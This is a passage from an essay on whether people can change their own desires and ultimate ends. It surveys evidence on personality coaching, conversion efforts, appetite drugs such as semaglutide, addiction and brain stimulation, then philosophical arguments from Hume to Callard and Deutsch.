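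Self-ratings are weak evidence here, because someone who has spent four months trying to be outgoing will want to believe it worked. Stieger and colleagues (2021) therefore also asked friends and relatives for ratings when they gave about 1,500 adults a coaching app for three months. By their own ratings, users changed about half a standard deviation more than people still waiting for the app. Friends and relatives noticed a change in people who wanted to increase a trait, but not in those who wanted to reduce one. The changes were still there three months later.

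A person can act more outgoing without enjoying company more. In 2019 Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie had people act extraverted for a week. On average they felt better than a comparison group, but the more introverted participants gained less and felt more tired and less like themselves. A week of acting differently didn't change their tastes. Perhaps months would, but we can't tell from the longer studies, which mostly measured traits and behaviour.

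Personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, power or helping others, change slowly in adults. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people who held a value more strongly than others did at the start usually still did at the end. Few of them may have tried to change their values, so this doesn't show that people can't. Roccas and colleagues (2014) found that people are more satisfied with their values than with their traits and less inclined to change them. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) found that spending about half an hour reading and writing about why helping others matters led students to rate it as more important, in one experiment for at least four weeks. But the researchers chose the value rather than the students, and nobody knows whether the change lasted for years.

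### Sexual orientation and celibacy

Few people have tried harder to change a desire than gay men and lesbians whose families or churches condemned them. They have tried prayer, talk therapy, dating the other sex and, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, electric shocks or nausea-inducing drugs paired with erotic pictures. In 2009 an American Psychological Association task force reviewed 83 studies of these efforts and concluded that lasting change was uncommon. In the better early experiments, some men became less aroused by all sexual material but did not become reliably attracted to women.

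Dehlin and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,612 current and former Mormons who had experienced same-sex attraction. More than a thousand had tried to change their sexual orientation, often for many years. Only one of them now identified as heterosexual and reported being attracted exclusively to the other sex. The participants were volunteers, so people who had succeeded might have stayed away, but there would have to be very many of them to change the overall result. The best-known study reporting successful change, by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer in 2003, relied on telephone interviews with 200 people who said they had changed. Many were recruited through organisations that promoted therapy to change sexual orientation. Spitzer apologised for the study in 2012 and said he had no way of knowing whether their accounts were true.

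These efforts also seem to do harm. In a survey of more than 25,000 young LGBTQ Americans, Green and colleagues (2020) found that those who had undergone such efforts were more than twice as likely as those who hadn't to report a recent suicide attempt. The programmes may not account for the whole difference, because hostile families may push children into them and also make those children miserable in other ways. Still, there is no good evidence of any benefit that would justify the risk.

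Sexual attraction can change without anyone trying to change it. The psychologist Lisa Diamond followed 79 non-heterosexual women for ten years, and about two-thirds changed the label they used for their sexuality at least once. A new label doesn't necessarily mean a change in attraction, but some of the women's attractions shifted too. So a desire can change over time even if people can't change it by deciding to.

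Many religious traditions instead ask people to give up sex whether or not the desire goes away. Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former monk, estimated in 1990 that about half of American Catholic priests were celibate at any given time. His estimate is rough because he based it on interviews and his work with patients. Even an exact figure would describe only conduct, since one celibate priest may never have felt much desire, another may have lost it with age, and a third may still struggle with it. To learn whether a vow changes desire, researchers would have to ask people about their desires before they took it and for years afterwards, and compare them with people of the same age who took no vow.

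### Avoiding temptation

Resisting a desire often works. Hofmann and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults devices that prompted them several times a day to report what they wanted. People acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist, and on about 17% of those they tried to resist. But they still had to feel a desire to resist it, and avoiding temptation, for example by staying away from a cake shop, is easier than resisting it.

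Some people commit in advance to a penalty for giving in to an appetite. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who didn't. The difference persisted in a surprise test at one year, when no money was at stake. The account gave people a financial reason not to smoke without making cigarettes any less attractive.

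A new situation can also remove the cues that produce a desire. The sociologist Lee Robins found that about a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam had become addicted to narcotics, usually heroin. About half of these men tried narcotics again after going home, but only around 5% became addicted again within the first year. Heroin was harder to get in America, and the men had left behind the places and people they associated with it. They didn't move home in order to quit, but their experience suggests that moving away may help an addict more than staying in the same place and relying on willpower.

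### Drugs that reduce appetite

After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which helps people feel full. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, acts on the same receptors and lasts long enough for one injection a week. In a 2017 trial by Blundell and colleagues, 30 people with obesity took semaglutide for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve. When they could eat as much as they liked, they ate 24% fewer calories on semaglutide than on the placebo. The drug also changed what they wanted. They felt less hungry and had fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty food.

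The change lasts about as long as the treatment. West and colleagues found that people on semaglutide or the similar drug tirzepatide lost 14.7 kg on average and regained about 0.8 kg a month after stopping. At that rate, they would regain all the weight in about 18 months (14.7/0.8). Nobody in these studies had been off these drugs for more than a year, so the timeline beyond that is a projection, but *Resistant and Refractory Obesity* cites a trial in which people regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping semaglutide. People regained weight faster after weight-loss drugs than after diet programmes, even when they had lost the same amount. West and colleagues suggest that dieters learn ways of coping with hunger, while people on a drug have less hunger and so get less practice. That is plausible, but coaching people during or after treatment didn't slow the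 regain.

Many people who take GLP-1 drugs to lose weight also report less interest in alcohol. In a survey described in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026), nearly half of the drinkers who started one said they had cut back within three months. People who start a weight-loss drug may also be trying to live more healthily in general, so randomised trials are better evidence of whether the drug itself reduces drinking.

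In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 problem drinkers either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. None was trying to drink less, which makes it easier to separate the drug's effect from the person's resolve. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days.

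The same people also came to a laboratory stocked with their favourite drink. They could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before starting, and could then drink as they pleased for two hours. Semaglutide made no detectable difference to whether they drank or how long they waited. But among the 25 with complete data, those on the drug drank less and reached a lower breath alcohol level. The drug seems to have done more to help people stop once they had started than to make them reluctant to start.

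*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Copenhagen, with 108 people who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. Everyone was offered therapy, and half got a full dose of semaglutide for 26 weeks. At the start, they drank heavily (about five drinks for a man or four for a woman) on 57% of days. This fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjusting for differences at the start, the drug accounted for 13.7 points, or about four fewer heavy drinking days a month. (NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) calls the first figure a 41.1% reduction, but a fall from 57% of days to about 16% is a reduction of nearly three-quarters.) Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide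 and 6.1 with placebo.

There are two reasons to be cautious about what these people felt. Nausea affected 57% of those on semaglutide and 7% of those on placebo, so many could probably guess which treatment they were getting, despite wearing blindfolds and headphones during injections. The placebo group also reported drinking about a kilogram less pure alcohol a month, yet a marker of drinking in their blood didn't fall. They may have exaggerated, or already cut down before the first blood test. The marker did fall in the semaglutide group, which is good evidence that the drug reduced drinking.

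It is less clear why it did. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, note that people may drink less because they feel sick or full, not because they find alcohol less rewarding. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation because it usually passes. An older drug of the same kind, exenatide, reduced the brain's response to pictures of alcohol, although it didn't reduce heavy drinking overall. In an eight-week trial of semaglutide pills with 50 people, the drug reduced craving in daily life (CU Anschutz, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*, 2026). But according to Singh and Das, it didn't significantly reduce the craving that researchers provoked in the laboratory. They add that no trial has shown any benefit after people stop taking the drug. The Copenhagen trial couldn't have shown one, because researchers collected no data on drinking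 after it ended (AJMC, 2026).

Two older medicines for alcoholism work in different ways. Disulfiram makes people ill if they drink. Like the Philippine savings account, it changes the consequences of a choice, and a person who takes it may want a drink as much as ever. Naltrexone blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids, which contribute to the pleasure of drinking. A 2010 review by Rösner and colleagues combined 50 trials with nearly 7,800 patients and found that naltrexone reduced the risk of heavy drinking to about 83% of the risk with placebo. Some doctors tell patients to take it just before they drink, so that they repeatedly drink without the usual pleasure and the desire fades, as a rat loses interest in a light that no longer comes with food. If this works, the drug helps the patient unlearn the desire instead of just suppressing it.

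Drugs can also change sexual desire. Rösler and Witztum (1998) gave 30 men with severe sexual disorders, most of them attracted to children, monthly injections that almost stopped their bodies from making testosterone. The men reported an average of 48 unwanted fantasies a week before treatment and none during it. The study had no placebo group, and the men had strong reasons to say they were cured. But Landgren and colleagues (2020) compared a similar drug with a placebo in 52 men who had sought help for attraction to children, and within two weeks the men given the drug scored lower on a set of risk factors for offending. These drugs weaken sexual desire as a whole, and there's no good evidence that they can redirect it towards adults. Desire usually returns when testosterone does.

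### Changes that nobody chose

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their brains. With the electrode in the right place, a rat may press thousands of times an hour until it collapses, and some rats have starved because they chose the current over food. This reward doesn't depend on taste, smell or bodily need.

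Experience with patients suggests that giving people direct control over their rewards would not reliably help them want what they approve of. A 1986 report described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. The electrode also gave her erotic sensations, and she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and developing a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She could adjust the current but could not control her desire for it, and at times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

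Treatment can also create wants that the patient never had. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, and some patients who take them start to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients, Weintraub and colleagues found such problems in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of those not taking them. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) describe a Dutch man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music, but a few months later he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and soon listened to almost nothing else. He was happy with his new taste, though neither he nor his doctors had chosen it. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

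Milder stimulation can help people change in the direction they want. *Right inferior frontal gyrus theta-burst stimulation reduces smoking behaviors* reports that smokers had less craving immediately after magnetic pulses to part of the frontal cortex. They also smoked less and had less craving from withdrawal over the next 24 hours. Even if larger trials confirm these results, they show a benefit lasting only a day.

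Addiction shows the same lack of control over a longer period. Most people who become addicted chose to take the drug, but not to keep wanting it after it stopped being much fun. A 2004 review by Hughes, Keely and Naud found that only about 3–5% of smokers who try to quit without help are still not smoking six to twelve months later. Yet more than half of Americans who ever smoked have now quit, often after many attempts. So an unwanted desire can be very hard to overcome in any one attempt without being permanent.

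### Does taking a drug count as changing your reward function?

In the broad sense of the term, a drug that reduces appetite does change a person's reward function. A woman who used to want dessert for its own sake, and no longer does because of her weekly injection, has different ends until the drug wears off. She also made this change on purpose. Someone who locks the fridge instead is still hungry.

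In the strict sense, semaglutide may change only an input to the reward function and leave the function itself the same. If food works like water for a thirsty animal, its reward depends on how far the body is from its set point. The drug may make a hungry woman's brain register that she is nearly full, so that a meal she needs gives her little reward. When the drug wears off, her brain registers her body's state accurately again and she feels hungry, which fits the finding that people tend to regain weight after they stop taking it.

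If semaglutide worked only by creating false fullness, it should do little for habits that have nothing to do with calories. The evidence is mixed. In Hendershot's trial, smokers on the drug cut down more than those on placebo, but there were only 13 of them. Klausen and colleagues found no detectable difference among 31 smokers. In the trial of semaglutide pills, people on the drug used cannabis on fewer days. A clear effect on smoking in a large trial would suggest that the drug reduces the weights on several rewards at once, rather than just imitating the fullness that follows a meal.

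A defender of fixed reward functions could call that an input too, and could say the same about testosterone. To keep the claim from becoming empty, we could require a change in the rule to outlast its cause. By that standard, none of the drugs people take to control their appetites has clearly changed an inborn reward. The case is stronger for addictive drugs, because repeated use changes the brain. Rigoli counts these drugs as innate rewards, since they produce euphoria in nearly everyone, and thinks comparable changes happen in chronic pain. In rats, the increased pull of a drug can last for months after the last dose. So the most convincing examples of lasting change to an inborn reward seem to be changes people don't want.

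### Do the biological basics resist change more than acquired tastes?

Some evidence suggests that appetites and tastes resist deliberate change. Six months of eating differently did not change how much people liked sweetness, and hunger increases when people lose weight. But people come to enjoy chilli and coffee, and dieters lose some of their craving for particular foods.

Whether a desire is inborn is only a rough guide to how easily someone can change it. Cigarette addiction is acquired, yet it is harder to get rid of than many inborn dislikes. Adults' values are also stable, though they are at least partly learned. The amount of salt people prefer can change within months, although a liking for salt appears in infancy with little sign that babies have to learn it.

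How far people can change an appetite may depend on whether the body resists the change. Someone who eats less gets hungrier, and a smoker who quits goes into withdrawal, so both feel worse at first. Someone who gives up sugar in her coffee creates no shortage for her body to correct, and after a few weeks she may find sweetened coffee too sweet. The body's resistance would also explain why weight-loss surgery has longer-lasting effects than dieting. In a Swedish study led by Lars Sjöström, people who had an operation to shrink or bypass the stomach were still 18% below their original weight after twenty years. These operations can reduce appetite as well as the room for food, partly by changing the hormones the gut releases, so patients don't have to resist the same hunger every day.

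Sexual orientation doesn't fit this explanation well, since it resists change even though nothing like hunger or withdrawal maintains it. Nobody knows exactly what keeps it stable. Its stability is a good reason not to assume that enough effort will change a desire just because the body has no obvious way of maintaining it.

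## Can anyone choose their own ultimate ends?

People who diet, take semaglutide or give up cigarettes usually want something that the old desire gets in the way of, such as a longer life or their family's trust. They use some of their desires to change others. This suggests a general argument that nobody can choose what they ultimately want:

1. Nobody deliberately changes an end without a motive for changing it.
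2. The motive comes from an end the person already has.
3. If the person chose that end too, they needed a still earlier one to choose it by, and their earliest ends came from heredity and upbringing.
4. Therefore nobody chooses their ultimate ends.

Suppose a man takes up meditation to become less ambitious, because he wants peace of mind. Perhaps he chose to value peace of mind after reading the Stoics. But he read them because he was anxious and wanted relief, and he never decided to dislike anxiety.

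### Hume, Schopenhauer and Strawson

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. But he can't give a reason for hating pain, because he doesn't hate it for the sake of anything else. Hume thought every series of reasons like this must stop somewhere, since otherwise people would want each thing only for the sake of the next. In his view, people's ultimate ends come from their feelings, and they use reason to work out how to achieve them.

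Arthur Schopenhauer won a Norwegian prize in 1839 for an essay on whether self-consciousness can prove that the will is free. Janaway (2012), in *Necessity, responsibility and character*, quotes his example of a man who finishes work at six o'clock and tells himself that he could go to the theatre or leave town for ever, but is freely going home to his wife. Schopenhauer compares him to pond water that thinks it could boil away but is freely choosing to lie still. The man can do what he wills, but asking whether he can also will what he wills requires imagining a second will behind the first, and then a third behind that.

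Schopenhauer also believed that character is inborn and never changes. In *Essay on the Freedom of the Will*, he claims that two children with the same upbringing can have very different characters and will keep them into old age. He thinks teaching can only correct people's beliefs, so a cruel man who learns that cruelty loses him customers may behave better without becoming kinder. The claim that character never changes is too strong, since personalities change somewhat over a lifetime. Janaway argues that the case against free will doesn't need this claim, because what I do today depends on the character I have today, even if my character changes over time.

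Galen Strawson gives the most explicit version of the regress in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). He argues that people can choose how to be only if they already have some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences and ideals. To be responsible for P1, they must have chosen it by earlier principles, P2, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. Chance doesn't help, because if a random event in someone's brain makes them kinder, they are merely lucky. A self that stands apart from a person's character and decides which desires to follow wouldn't help either, because its decisions would also depend on the way it is.

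Strawson argues against a very demanding kind of responsibility, the kind that could make it just to send someone to hell forever. But he accepts that people can change themselves in certain respects, and says that North Americans tend to exaggerate this and Europeans perhaps underestimate it.

Hume and Strawson are talking about different series. Hume follows a man's reasons at a single moment to what he wants for its own sake, while Strawson goes back through a person's life to what they started with. The conclusion that nobody can choose their ultimate ends is true but unsurprising if it refers to the ends people start with, since nobody exists before having them. It doesn't follow if it refers to the ends people now have for their own sake.

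Blaise Pascal's advice to unbelievers shows why. Pascal argued that it is in our interest to believe in God, and told those who agreed but couldn't believe to take holy water and have masses said until they did. Suppose a man who is afraid of hell does this in order to come to love God. Twenty years later his fear has gone, and he loves God for God's own sake and would go on doing so if he learned that there was no hell.

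The premises do limit which ends people will choose to acquire. A loving mother would refuse a pill that would make her perfectly content but indifferent to her children, because she would judge the result by what she cares about now.

### Wanting to want

The man who meditates to become less ambitious has a second-order desire, which is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that the ability to form such desires is an essential difference between people and other creatures. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he used the term "second-order volition" for cases where people want a desire to move them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, but this isn't a second-order volition if he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

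Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. A "wanton" addict has the same craving and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A willing addict is glad to be addicted and, according to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get the desire back if he lost it. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict lacks free will because he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. He thinks the willing addict also lacks free will, because he would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but still takes it freely.

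Frankfurt classed young children and all nonhuman animals as wantons. Some chimpanzees do seem to manage their impulses. In a 2007 experiment by Theodore Evans and Michael Beran, sweets piled up in a container until a chimpanzee took them. The chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys, and they played with the toys more when the container was within reach than when it wasn't. But they may only have wanted more sweets, without wanting to be less greedy.

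Second-order desires don't refute the argument. The unwilling addict wants to change his desires, but that is another desire, and it may come from his upbringing. Frankfurt can accept all the premises, because he thinks people have free will if they are free to have the will they want, even if they didn't choose to want it.

*It's Easy Being Free* points out that people can also settle such a conflict by revising the second-order volition to fit the first-order one, and that this can be the more rational choice. A gay man whose church taught him to want to be straight may eventually stop wanting that. It would be strange to call the wish to be straight his real self just because it was a desire about a desire.

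Gary Watson made this objection in general terms in *Free Agency* (1975). He argues that second-order desires are only more desires, and that people can be as indifferent to them as the wanton is to his craving. If a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to give it authority, there is another regress. If it doesn't, it is unclear why the craving needed a second-order desire. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt later asked a similar question.

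Watson thinks the important distinction is between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking it would be good in any way. Watson also contrasts two men who desire sex, only one of whom values it. That man decides that celibacy will be the most fulfilling life for him, but regards giving up sex as a loss. The other thinks that his desires are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by resisting them.

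Watson's distinction explains better than Frankfurt's theory why the addict's craving can seem alien to him. But people acquire their values too, and the second man probably learned his from somebody. The distinction casts doubt on the second premise only if judging something to be good can create a motive that the person didn't already have.

### Can reason supply an end?

Watson contrasts Hume's view of reason with Plato's. In reinforcement learning terms, Hume thought reason could estimate values but not set the reward function, while Plato thought it could do both.

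Schopenhauer sides with Hume. In *The World as Will and Representation*, Schopenhauer writes that people don't want something because they first know that it is good. They want it, and call it good as a result. (He blames Spinoza, among others, for getting this backwards, although Spinoza's *Ethics* makes the same point as he does.)

Thomas Nagel rejects the second premise in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He agrees that people who act on purpose have some desire to do what they do, but he thinks their reasoning can produce that desire. Hunger arises without reasoning, but a woman may want to learn Italian now because she realises she will need it next summer. Saying that she "must have wanted to" only repeats that the reason moved her. Nagel thinks the same is true of other people's interests, so someone else's pain can be a reason for me to help whether or not I already care about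 them.

A follower of Hume will answer that the woman already cared about her future. Some people hardly care about theirs, and they can follow the same reasoning and still not study the grammar. But this doesn't settle the matter, because Nagel could say that such people are failing to respond to a reason. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Normativity and the Will*, a review of essays by R. Jay Wallace, endorses his point that Hume's followers can't just show that moral requirements must be able to motivate people. They must also assume that all motivation traces back to desires that reason doesn't guide. That assumption is more or less the second premise, so the argument can't prove it.

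In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need a principle they can endorse, and they find one in their idea of who they are, for example a mother or a scientist. Following Kant, she argues that anyone who values anything in this way must also value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to reflect and set ends. To be consistent, they must then value other people's humanity too.

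Both steps are open to doubt. A gangster might value being a gangster without thinking about his humanity, or value his own humanity but nobody else's. Korsgaard can call him inconsistent, but a Humean will say that the charge moves the gangster only if he cares about being consistent.

Bernard Williams argued in 1979 that people's reasons for acting depend on what they already care about. He used the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insist that he become a soldier like his ancestors, though he hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if sound deliberation couldn't lead Owen from his present motives to enlisting, his family would be wrong to say he had a reason to enlist. But Williams also thought deliberation could create new desires, for example when people vividly imagine what a choice would be like. So even on a broadly Humean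 view, deliberation can do more than find the means to fixed ends.

Arguments sometimes change what people do. In a 2020 study of more than 1,000 students, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer had some discuss the ethics of eating meat and others discuss charitable giving. Afterwards, the proportion of campus meals with meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. Nagel could say that the students had recognised a reason, while Hume could say that they already disliked cruelty and had learned how farms treat animals. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to test whether an argument alone could make people care about animals if they didn't care at all before.

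Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects that if rationality is only efficiency in pursuing one's ends, as Hume's view implies, nobody's final ends can be irrational, not even those of a man who spends his evenings howling at the moon. A Humean can accept this and say that the man is peculiar rather than irrational. That reply seems tolerable for howling, but less so for someone who prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild headache today.

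Even if Nagel and Korsgaard are right, people might not choose their ends in the usual sense. If reason requires a woman to care about strangers in pain, she can't choose whether they matter, just as she can't choose whether seven is prime. (Korsgaard would say that the woman gives herself this law.) But some of her ends would still come from something other than her earlier ends, which contradicts the second premise.

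### Learning to love classical music

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a more gradual way to acquire a new end. An aspirant tries to acquire a value that she only partly grasps. For example, someone who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music can't yet fully see what is good about it, because she would have to love it already. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she will understand better later.

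Callard offers this as an answer to Strawson. Suppose someone chooses a new value. If it follows from her old values, she seems only to have worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, her choice seems arbitrary. Callard thinks the aspirant avoids both problems because she is guided by the value she is trying to acquire. Her later self, who appreciates the music, sets the standard for her earlier efforts.

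A woman finds Brahms dull but goes to a concert every week because she suspects she is missing something. A Humean can explain this by motives she already has, such as wanting to relax or to impress her friends. We can test each explanation by offering her another way to get what she supposedly wants. If she only wanted to relax, a hot bath would do as well, and if she only wanted to impress her friends, she could memorise a few opinions about Brahms. If she turns down both, she must want something else.

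The Humean can then say that she has always wanted to enjoy whatever is worth enjoying, which is plausible and probably explains why she started. But she could have satisfied such a general desire by learning about wine, and she can't learn from it what to listen for. When she bought her first ticket, she didn't yet want the things she comes to love, such as the way a theme returns in another key. Stigler and Becker would say that she has only built up "music capital", but that doesn't explain why she wanted any.

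So her motive for starting may well come from an old end, as the second premise requires, but her old ends don't include the new one. She also can't guarantee success. If she is like the students who hardly enjoyed music, ten years of concerts may leave her as bored as before.

Callard's account also assumes that what a person is learning to value is worth valuing. A man who joins a cult may feel that he is working towards a value he doesn't yet fully understand, and after a few years he may be grateful for what he has learned. His psychology could be very similar to the concertgoer's. But if his later self doesn't see more clearly what is valuable, it is hard to justify judging his earlier self by the later one's standards.

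### Choosing without knowing what you will want

Sometimes people know that a choice will change what they want, but not how. L. A. Paul discusses such cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014), and her main example is having a first child. She argues that nobody can know beforehand what it will be like for them, and that it may also change what they care about.

Suppose a woman rates life without children at 8 out of 10 and life with them at 3. If she had a child, she would rate life with children at 9 and life without them at 2. She shouldn't have a child according to her present ratings, but she should according to her later ones. The usual advice to choose whatever has the highest expected value doesn't specify which ratings to use. In real life, she also wouldn't know her later ratings when she had to decide.

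Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) described a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He eventually had children and became as boring as he had predicted, but he hadn't predicted that he would be happy about it.

Paul suggests that people can make such a choice by asking whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences will be like. Critics reply that people can learn a lot from others who have made the same choice, so they don't have to decide blindly. Either way, the parents act on ends they already have, such as curiosity or a wish for a family. They choose to undergo the change without choosing each of the ends that come with it.

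### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. The fox doesn't choose to lose interest, and Elster contrasts this with Stoics and Buddhists, who deliberately try to want less and have a reason for doing so.

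An observer can't easily tell whether someone has only adjusted to necessity or has learned to like their situation for its own sake, because the person is content either way. One test is to make the missing option available again. Suppose a woman has to leave the city for a village and comes to prefer it there. If she moves back as soon as she can afford to, she had probably only adjusted, but if she stays, she may have learned to like village life for its own sake.

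Other animals seem to adjust their preferences too. In 2010 Louisa Egan, Paul Bloom and Laurie Santos had capuchin monkeys and four-year-old children choose between options they couldn't see. Afterwards, both the monkeys and the children tended to avoid the option they had turned down. They had chosen blindly, so the choice couldn't simply have revealed what they already liked. The researchers measured small preferences among treats and toys, which is far from giving up an ambition, but the monkeys' preferences shifted without any new taste or smell to explain the change.

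The regress argument doesn't apply to these changes, because its premises only concern deliberate ones. Even if nobody chooses their ultimate ends, a person's ends could change completely between twenty and sixty through adaptation, habit and imitation.

### Overriding a desire and removing it

The physicist David Deutsch believes that people can override any inborn desire. He bases this on his theory of how people think. Deutsch (2019) argues that people learn language and other behaviour by guessing at its meaning and criticising their guesses. He attributes "aping", or imitation without understanding, to "inborn hacks" and says that it can produce only fairly simple behaviour. He writes that creativity "is needed" to come up with a new guess about the purpose of an action. On the podcast Do Explain, he argues that neither genes nor the environment explain human choices. On this view, people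 can criticise an inborn urge and decide not to act on it.

If choosing your own ultimate ends means being able to act against any inborn desire, there is good evidence that at least some people can do it. In the 1981 Irish hunger strike, ten men refused food until they died. But overriding a desire doesn't remove it. Volunteers in the Minnesota starvation experiment mostly kept to their diet, but they still dreamed about food.

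We can often tell whether people have lost a desire or are only overriding it by watching them when they are tired, drunk or distracted. Someone who overrides a desire for cigarettes is more likely to give in at those times, while someone who has lost the desire has nothing to give in to. Another sign is whether they have to make an effort. Watson's celibate may have to make one every day, whereas the patients whose testosterone production had almost stopped reported no unwanted fantasies to resist.

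There is much less evidence that criticism can remove an inborn desire. Many people with a spider phobia already agree that the spider in their bath is harmless but still fear it. Öst's patients lost most of their fear by approaching what they feared, not by hearing a better argument. Approaching a spider could be called criticism of an unspoken idea about spiders, but if everything that changes a desire counts as criticism, the claim that criticism can change any desire no longer predicts which methods will work.

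Overriding is also compatible with all three premises. The hunger strikers overrode their hunger because they cared about their comrades and their cause. To reject the second premise, Deutsch would have to show that a new idea about what to want can motivate someone even if it appeals to none of their existing desires.

But Deutsch's view suggests another answer to the regress. He follows Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge doesn't need a foundation, because people can criticise any of their ideas in the light of others. Otto Neurath had earlier compared knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, and in time they might replace them all. If ends are like this, people never choose all of them at once, but they may be able to replace any one of them.

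It is an open question how many of their ultimate ends people can change. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) argues that people can criticise and redirect attitudes such as resentment and indignation in endless ways, but that the general framework of these attitudes comes with human society and nobody could decide to give it up. He compares it to our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which we didn't choose but can still refine. The evidence on sexual orientation and hunger suggests that some desires are equally hard to remove, whatever a person thinks of them.

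### Where an end comes from and what it is for

Everyone's ends began with biology and upbringing. This origin shows that they are still biological only if an end keeps the content of whatever produced it. Without that premise, it doesn't follow that a scientist who works through the night is really after food, sex or status.

Something that began as a means to one end need not remain a means to that end. Nintendo began in 1889 as a maker of playing cards, but its video games today are not a way of selling cards. Parental love evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but people who adopt a child can love it just as much. The rats in Parkinson's experiment kept working for a cue after they had come to dislike the sugar that had made the cue attractive.

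Watson makes a related point about wants at a single moment, which is that the same want can have different sources. A person can want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because she enjoys eating. People who start from the same motive can also end up wanting different things. Two students might both take up medicine to please their parents, and one might come to care about curing people while the other comes to care about money.

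To find out what an end is for, we have to ask what would satisfy the person now. Suppose a man started giving to charity to impress a woman he liked. If he still only wants to impress people, he will prefer a gala dinner with his name on the programme to an anonymous gift that does ten times as much good. If he chooses the anonymous gift even when nobody will find out, his end has changed.

The man may keep giving partly because helping people feels good, and this feeling may be inborn. He could then want to help strangers for their own sake but still need an inborn reward to sustain that desire. Someone who believes the reward function is fixed in the strict sense can therefore accept that the man's end has changed.

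People can also move a long way from their first ends by steps that each have an ordinary motive. Imagine a woman who goes into science at twenty because she wants to be admired. By thirty she also cares about getting things right, and she notices that she is tempted to exaggerate her results to win admiration. So she finds a blunt colleague to check her work and stops reading about herself. At fifty she would rather find her own mistake than win a prize. Premises 1 to 3 hold at every step, and she never chose the wish for admiration she started with. But she deliberately weakened that wish for the sake of an end she didn't have at twenty.

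Anyone who thinks she is still really working for admiration has to explain why she now gives it up when it conflicts with the truth. But she can have created her ends entirely by herself only if the second or third premise is false. Nagel and Korsgaard offer a way to reject the second, which works if reason can motivate her without relying on anything she already wanted. The third is much harder to reject, because doing so would mean that she chose her ends before she had any.
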